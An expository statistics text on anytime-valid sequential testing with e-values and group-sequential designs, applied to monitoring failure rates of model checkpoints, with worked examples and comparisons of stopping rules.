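A stopping time may use only what is in the record, but people with different records may influence when an evaluation stops. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) illustrates the danger with a fair coin. A bettor's wealth grows by half after heads and falls by half after tails, so the bet is fair. A second observer sees each toss one round early. The bettor plays the first round, and plays the second only if this observer has seen that it will be heads.

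| First toss | Second toss | Rounds played | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 1.5 |
| tails | heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

The final wealth averages 1.25, so it is not an e-value. Queued scores can cause the same problem. If a manager can see that the next ten answers are all passes and stops the test before they enter the calculation, the final wealth overstates the evidence. Another team's evaluation can give the manager the same advance information if that team has already run the same items on the same checkpoint.

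This leak does not invalidate a single alarm at 20, because Ville's inequality holds whatever the reason for stopping. The leak causes problems when evaluators use the final wealth as an e-value, by multiplying it into the next test, averaging it with others or entering it in e-BH. In the worst case, it multiplies the false discovery rate of e-BH by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, the same factor as for p-values, which is about 4.3 for K = 40 evaluations.

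Outside information is harmless if an acceptable model's chance of failing the next item, given that information, stays at or below the limit. When the checkpoint is frozen and the items are newly drawn, neither the training loss nor another team's results can raise that chance above the limit. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where each new set of results depends on the past only through the inputs that the evaluators choose. They warn that this condition can fail when experiments run asynchronously.

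Some tests are valid only for someone who sees less than the full data. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, consider the null hypothesis that a series of zeros and ones is independent, with a constant probability of a one. They look at two ways to test it:

- Universal inference compares the best fit under the null hypothesis with models in which each result depends on the last. It is valid for someone who sees all the data.
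- A conformal test martingale is good at finding sudden changes. It is valid only if the stopping rule uses nothing but the ranks on which it bets.

A monitor that averages the conformal martingale and universal inference should be able to detect both kinds of problem. The average is an e-value at any fixed time, but it may not be one when the stopping time depends on the data. Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 series of zeros and ones with 30% ones, for which the null hypothesis is true, and stopped each one at the first run of five zeros. At that point the conformal martingale averaged 1.39, when it should have averaged at most 1, and universal inference averaged 0.25.

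The rule works because it stops at a favourable moment. After five zeros in a row, the past contains more zeros than usual, so the next ranks tend to go against the bettor. The ranks alone don't fully show this pattern, which is visible in the raw data. If the training loss rises and falls with the raw scores, anyone who stops the monitor when the loss jumps could gain the same advantage.

With equal weights, the average of the two tests at this stopping time is 0.82, which is below 1. With 90% of the weight on the conformal martingale, it is about 1.28, so the average is not an e-process in general. Evaluators cannot rely on it unless they know every stopping rule someone might use.

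### What does it cost to repair the evidence?

An adjuster makes an e-process valid for any larger record. It is an increasing function A that the evaluators apply to the highest wealth so far, and it must satisfy

∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, integrated from 1 to infinity

One way to shrink a peak x into valid evidence is to take half its square root. Choe and Ramdas use A(x) = (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)² as their default because it keeps more of the evidence when the peak is very high. For moderate peaks, √x − 1 keeps more.

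| Highest wealth | ½√x | √x − 1 | Default adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 30.6 | 20.8 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99 | 118 |
| Peak needed to count as 20 | 1,600 | 441 | about 950 |

In the running example, reaching 441 takes about 228 items, compared with 112 to reach 20. In the simulation with runs of zeros, the adjusted conformal martingale had an average of 0.60, so evaluators could safely average it with universal inference. In another simulation, with a brief change in the data, the conformal martingale reached about 10,000, while the combination reached only about 100. Choe and Ramdas prove that some loss is unavoidable, because any increasing function of the highest wealth that repairs every e-process must be an adjuster.

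Anytime-valid p-values, or p-processes, remain valid without adjustment when the decision to stop uses a larger record. Like the alarm at 20, they limit an error probability over the whole path, whatever else people know. An e-process lacks this protection because better-informed timing can raise its average value. Adjusters use this difference by starting from the reciprocal of the highest wealth so far, which remains a p-process with the larger record, and turning it back into an e-process.

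Two teams that only need a joint alarm can do without adjusters. If each team takes half of the 5% false-alarm limit and raises an alarm at a threshold of 40, the probability that either raises a false alarm stays within 5%, whatever either team knows when it stops. At a true rate of 6%, reaching 40 takes about 138 items.

### What must the team record and agree in advance?

For the guarantee to cover real stopping decisions, the evaluators should settle the following before the first result.

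1. List the evaluations, the error rate for each kind of decision, and how the evaluations share α. If more evaluations may follow, fix the sequence of shares as well.
2. Name everyone who can stop, extend or pause a test, and log what they can see, including training curves, other teams' scores and answers that nobody has graded yet.
3. For each test, write down the record for which it is valid. If the people who can stop it see more, use its result only for an alarm at a fixed threshold, or apply an adjuster chosen in advance.
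4. Note which evaluations share items, transcripts or other sources of dependence. Average their e-values, and multiply only those that are valid given the earlier ones.
5. Enter scores in a fixed order and keep them hidden until they enter the calculation. If they arrive in batches, update the wealth only after a whole batch.
6. Log every look and every stop with its time, reason and current wealth, including tests that ended without an alarm.

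The team does not have to fix the exact stopping time in advance. If someone stops a test because of information outside the log, any alarm the test has already raised remains valid. If it has raised none, the team should not carry the test's wealth into the next test unchanged. The team can instead apply the adjuster √x − 1 to the peak wealth, which turns a peak of 15 into about 2.9, and continue from there with new items. It can also start again at 1, but the new test then needs its own share of α.

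## What does validity at every look cost compared with planned looks?

The main alternative to an anytime-valid test is a group-sequential design, in which the evaluators fix the number or timing of their looks in advance and set stricter thresholds to account for them. If they keep to the plan, they usually detect more problems than they would with an anytime-valid test on the same amount of data.

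The running example gives an idea of the cost. With a budget of 120 items, the betting test has a 63% chance of catching a checkpoint that fails 6% of items when the limit is 2%. A single planned test that raises an alarm at six or more failures has a 73% chance, and its false-alarm probability is 3.4%. (All figures for the 2% and 6% example below are hand calculations.)

Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar gap in simulated trials of a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. With 20 planned looks and a 2.5% significance level, a group-sequential design detected the effect in 86.1% of trials and a betting test in 72.3%. In other settings, the gap ranged from about 2 percentage points for large effects to 29 for small ones.

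### Dividing the error among planned looks

The simplest plan, a Bonferroni correction, divides α equally among the looks. It is stricter than necessary if the looks share data, because it counts a false alarm that occurs at several looks more than once.

Pocock's design also uses the same threshold at every look, but the threshold can be lower because its calculation accounts for the overlap. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the look number. The table shows the critical values for a standardised excess of failures, with five equally spaced looks and a total one-sided error of 5%.

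| Look | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

A single look would need a critical value of 1.645. O'Brien–Fleming's final critical value is close to this because it uses almost none of its alpha on the early looks, while Pocock gives up some power at the end for a better chance of stopping early. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) compares designs with four looks and finds that both need a larger maximum sample than a single test with the same power.

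Alpha spending allows a more flexible schedule. The evaluators choose a function that says how much of α they may have used by the time they have collected a fraction t of the planned data. One option, which *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) uses, is

α(t) = α × t^ρ

With α at 5% and ρ = 2, the evaluators can spend a total of 0.2% by the time they have a fifth of the data, 0.8% by two fifths and the full 5% by the end. They set the threshold at each look so that the probability of a first false alarm there equals the amount added since the previous look. If the second look comes at 45% of the data instead of 40%, the total by then is 1.0%. But they must not move a look because of the results so far, and they need to know the planned total amount of data to calculate t.

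The boundaries can also be optimised for a particular plan. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), optimising them reduced the expected sample size by about 5 to 10% compared with Pocock's design and a standard spending function.

### Twenty checkpoints under five rules

Suppose a developer plans to test twenty checkpoints on 100 fresh items each, with a limit of 2% and a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%. The five rules are:

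- **Bonferroni.** Test each checkpoint separately at 0.25%. This means raising an alarm at 8 or more failures in 100 items.
- **Pocock.** Pool all the items so far and raise an alarm if the p-value is at most 0.84%. That takes 7 failures after one checkpoint and 19 after five.
- **O'Brien–Fleming.** Raise an alarm when the total number of failures is at least 13 above the number expected at the limit. After ten checkpoints, this means 33 failures instead of the expected 20.
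- **One continuing account.** Bet on a failure rate of 6% and raise an alarm at a wealth of 20.
- **Twenty equal shares.** Open an account with one twentieth of the capital at each checkpoint and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20.

The usual normal approximation would set the O'Brien–Fleming surplus at 12. Because the distribution of rare failures is skewed, that surplus would give a false-alarm probability of about 5.5%, while a surplus of 13 would give about 4%.

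The table shows roughly how many items the evaluators test at a failure rate of 6% before the alarm. In the second column, every checkpoint has this rate. In the third, the first ten checkpoints are exactly at the limit instead. The first three rules allow an alarm only at the end of a checkpoint, while the betting rules allow one after any item.

| Rule | High from the start | Jump at the eleventh checkpoint |
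|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 400 | 400 |
| Pocock | 200 | 410 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 380 | 380 |
| One continuing account | 130 | 840 |
| Twenty equal shares | 240 | 230 |

If the problem exists from the start, the continuing account detects it fastest, even though it is valid at every look. This is consistent with the power figures above, because the planned designs give up early detection for more power at the end, and with 2,000 items they have far more data than they need. Planning helps most when the total sample is barely sufficient.

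The continuing account is the slowest of the five rules to detect a late jump because it has already lost most of its wealth on the good checkpoints. More than a quarter of these jumps are still undetected at the twentieth checkpoint. The shares avoid this problem and detect late jumps fastest.

Pooling can also delay a planned test. If the first ten checkpoints had no failures, the O'Brien–Fleming rule would start the eleventh with 20 fewer failures than expected, and detecting the jump would take about 880 items. The Bonferroni rule would still take 400 because it tests each checkpoint separately.

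### What if training continues to thirty checkpoints?

If the developer extends the run to thirty checkpoints and keeps applying the same rule, the O'Brien–Fleming rule's false-alarm probability rises from about 4% to about 9%, and Pocock's rises to about 6%. For the Bonferroni rule, thirty tests at 0.25% each allow a false-alarm probability of up to 7.5%. In this example, however, the probability of 8 or more failures is only 0.09% per checkpoint, so the total stays below 3%.

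The two betting rules stay within 5%. Equal shares leave no capital for accounts that open after the twentieth checkpoint, but the existing accounts can continue. Developers who expect an extension can keep some capital in reserve.

Evaluators can also validly extend a planned design if they act before it ends. They calculate its conditional error, which is the probability that the original plan would still raise a false alarm given the results so far, and use it as the level of a new test on the remaining data. Suppose the surplus under the O'Brien–Fleming rule is 8 failures after eighteen checkpoints. If the model is at the limit, the surplus has about a 2.2% chance of reaching 13, the alarm threshold, in the last two planned checkpoints. The evaluators may therefore drop the old plan and test the remaining twelve checkpoints at the 2.2% level, for instance by raising an alarm if there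 are 35 or more failures in 1,200 items.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that this method and betting are formally equivalent. Dividing the conditional error by α gives the bettor's wealth, here 2.2% / 5% = 0.44. The two usually end differently, because a planned test is designed to use its whole error allowance, which leaves the bettor with either 20 or nothing. If twenty checkpoints pass without an alarm, the conditional error is zero and the test cannot validly be extended. The usual betting test ends with some wealth left, which the evaluators can keep betting.

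Sokolova and Sokolov report that the group-sequential design's power fell to 10% with continuous monitoring. However, the simulated boundary was miscalibrated, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, so this result is not good evidence against planned designs. For normally distributed data, the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold at the 2.5% level rises only from about 2.13 with 20 looks to 2.24 with continuous monitoring, which should reduce power only slightly.

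### Where the loss comes from

The exact Ville identity of de la Peña and colleagues shows where a betting test loses power. For an alarm threshold b and a horizon of N items,

1 = b × P(alarm by N) + V + D + R

All the terms are calculated for a model that satisfies the null hypothesis. V is the average overshoot, counted as zero if there is no alarm. D is the average wealth the process loses before an alarm, which is zero for a martingale. R is the average wealth left at the horizon, counting only runs without an alarm.

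For the running example with 120 items and a true rate of exactly 2%, the terms are

1 ≈ 0.44 + 0.19 + 0 + 0.37

The false-alarm probability is therefore 0.44 / 20 = 2.2%. Overshoot accounts for about 1.0 of the 2.8 percentage points that the test leaves unused. The other 1.9 points (figures are rounded) are reserved for later looks, which never happen if testing stops at item 120. For a likelihood-ratio bet like this one, R is also the probability that an unsafe checkpoint at the target alternative gets through, which is 37% here.

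Validity at every look also widens confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, whatever the sample size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an interval that is valid at all times must eventually extend at least √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, but other factors add more width in practice. For 60 failures in 1,000 items, the earlier confidence sequence runs from 3.6% to 9.2%, while Wilson's interval for a single look runs from 4.7% to 7.6%. The confidence sequence is nearly twice as wide, partly because it mixes evenly over all rates, which makes its width in standard errors grow like √(ln n).

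### Can a test recover the lost power?

*Anytime Validity is Free* proves that any valid test with a fixed sample size has an anytime-valid version that gives the same result at the planned end. After each item, the evaluators calculate the final test's conditional error.

For the planned test of 120 items, which rejects at six failures, the conditional error starts at 3.4%. If four of the first 60 items fail, it rises to 34%, because two more failures would then be enough to reject. It reaches 100% at the sixth failure, when the evaluators can stop. The chance of catching a checkpoint with a 6% failure rate is still 73%. If the evaluators want to change the plan after item 60, they can use the current 34% as the level of the next test. But if the model finishes with five failures, the conditional error is zero, while the original betting test would still have a wealth of about 2.

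In the paper's comparison, which uses 100 normally distributed observations, a standard test had 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test had 79% power when it was given the true effect size, and 47% when the effect size had to be estimated from the data. The sequential version of the standard test has the full 91% power at observation 100.

A drawback of such a test is that its result may become certain only at the very end. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, therefore stop as soon as the predicted probability of rejection passes a threshold such as 95%. To compensate for these early rejections, they make the final test slightly stricter, for example by using a level of 4.75% instead of 5%, and find the threshold by simulation. In an example with 500 observations, the fixed test had a power of 0.90. With a maximum of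 510 observations, the predictive test had a power of 0.91 and a likelihood-ratio test had 0.44. The predictive test stopped after 384 observations on average. Its guarantee covers only looks up to the planned maximum, although Holmes and Walker call it anytime-valid.

De la Peña and colleagues keep the original bet and lower the alarm threshold. They test whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with at most 150 tosses. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.15 raises the false-alarm probability from 2.95% to 4.99% and the power from 64% to 71%. In the running example, with a horizon of 120 items, a threshold of 10 keeps the false-alarm probability to 4.9% and raises the chance of catching a 6% failure rate from 63% to 71%.

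Some of this gain is available even with no limit on how long testing lasts, because the overshoot is lost either way. In an example with exponentially distributed data, de la Peña and colleagues lower the threshold from 20 to 16 and keep the 5% guarantee indefinitely. This reduces the expected number of observations before an alarm from 121 to 113.

The evaluators can also change the bets as a deadline approaches. Suppose the wealth is 12, the alarm threshold is 20, and one coin toss remains. The coin is fair under the null hypothesis, but the bettor believes that heads has a probability of 80%. The growth-maximising bet stakes 60% of the wealth and can reach only 19.2, so it cannot raise an alarm. Staking slightly more than two thirds gives an 80% chance of an alarm if the bettor is right. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter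 Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) calculates the best bets for every combination of wealth and remaining observations. In trials with at most 50 patients, growth-maximising bets did worse than a standard adaptive design, but bets chosen to maximise power had done better than that design by the end of the trial. The larger stakes can leave the bettor with nothing, and the trial then cannot be extended.

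The table compares the methods on the running example with a budget of 120 items.

| Method | What the evaluators must fix beforehand | Chance of an alarm at a 6% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original bet, threshold 20 | The limit, α and the betting rule | 63% |
| Original bet, threshold 10 | Also the horizon and the distribution under the null hypothesis | 71% |
| Sequential version of the planned test | The sample size, the final test and the distribution under the null hypothesis | 73% |
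| Predictive test | The same, with a stricter final level and a simulated stopping threshold | at least 73% |

For pass/fail items, the extra requirement about the distribution is mild. Calculating everything at a failure rate of exactly 2% is enough, because lower rates make false alarms less likely. With partial scores, the original bet still works, but the other methods have no single distribution to simulate.

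### When there is too little data to decide

Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay*, presented at ICML in 2026, had too little data for either approach. It compared ways of running a language model under a time limit, such as giving one quick answer or generating several and choosing among them. An answer counted only if it was correct and arrived before the deadline. Gao replayed recorded outputs of Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks and tested the differences with a betting e-process.

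The leading method changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the e-value threshold of 20. The largest final e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two methods had different results on only three of 120 prompts. Correcting for all the comparisons in the study would have raised the threshold to 1,440.

Planned looks would not have helped with that comparison. If the methods are equally good, each of the three prompts is like a fair coin toss. Even if all three favour the same method, a single planned one-sided test gives a p-value of 1/8, or 12.5%, and betting everything on each prompt multiplies the starting stake by only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Both approaches need at least five prompts, all favouring the same method, to reach the 5% level.
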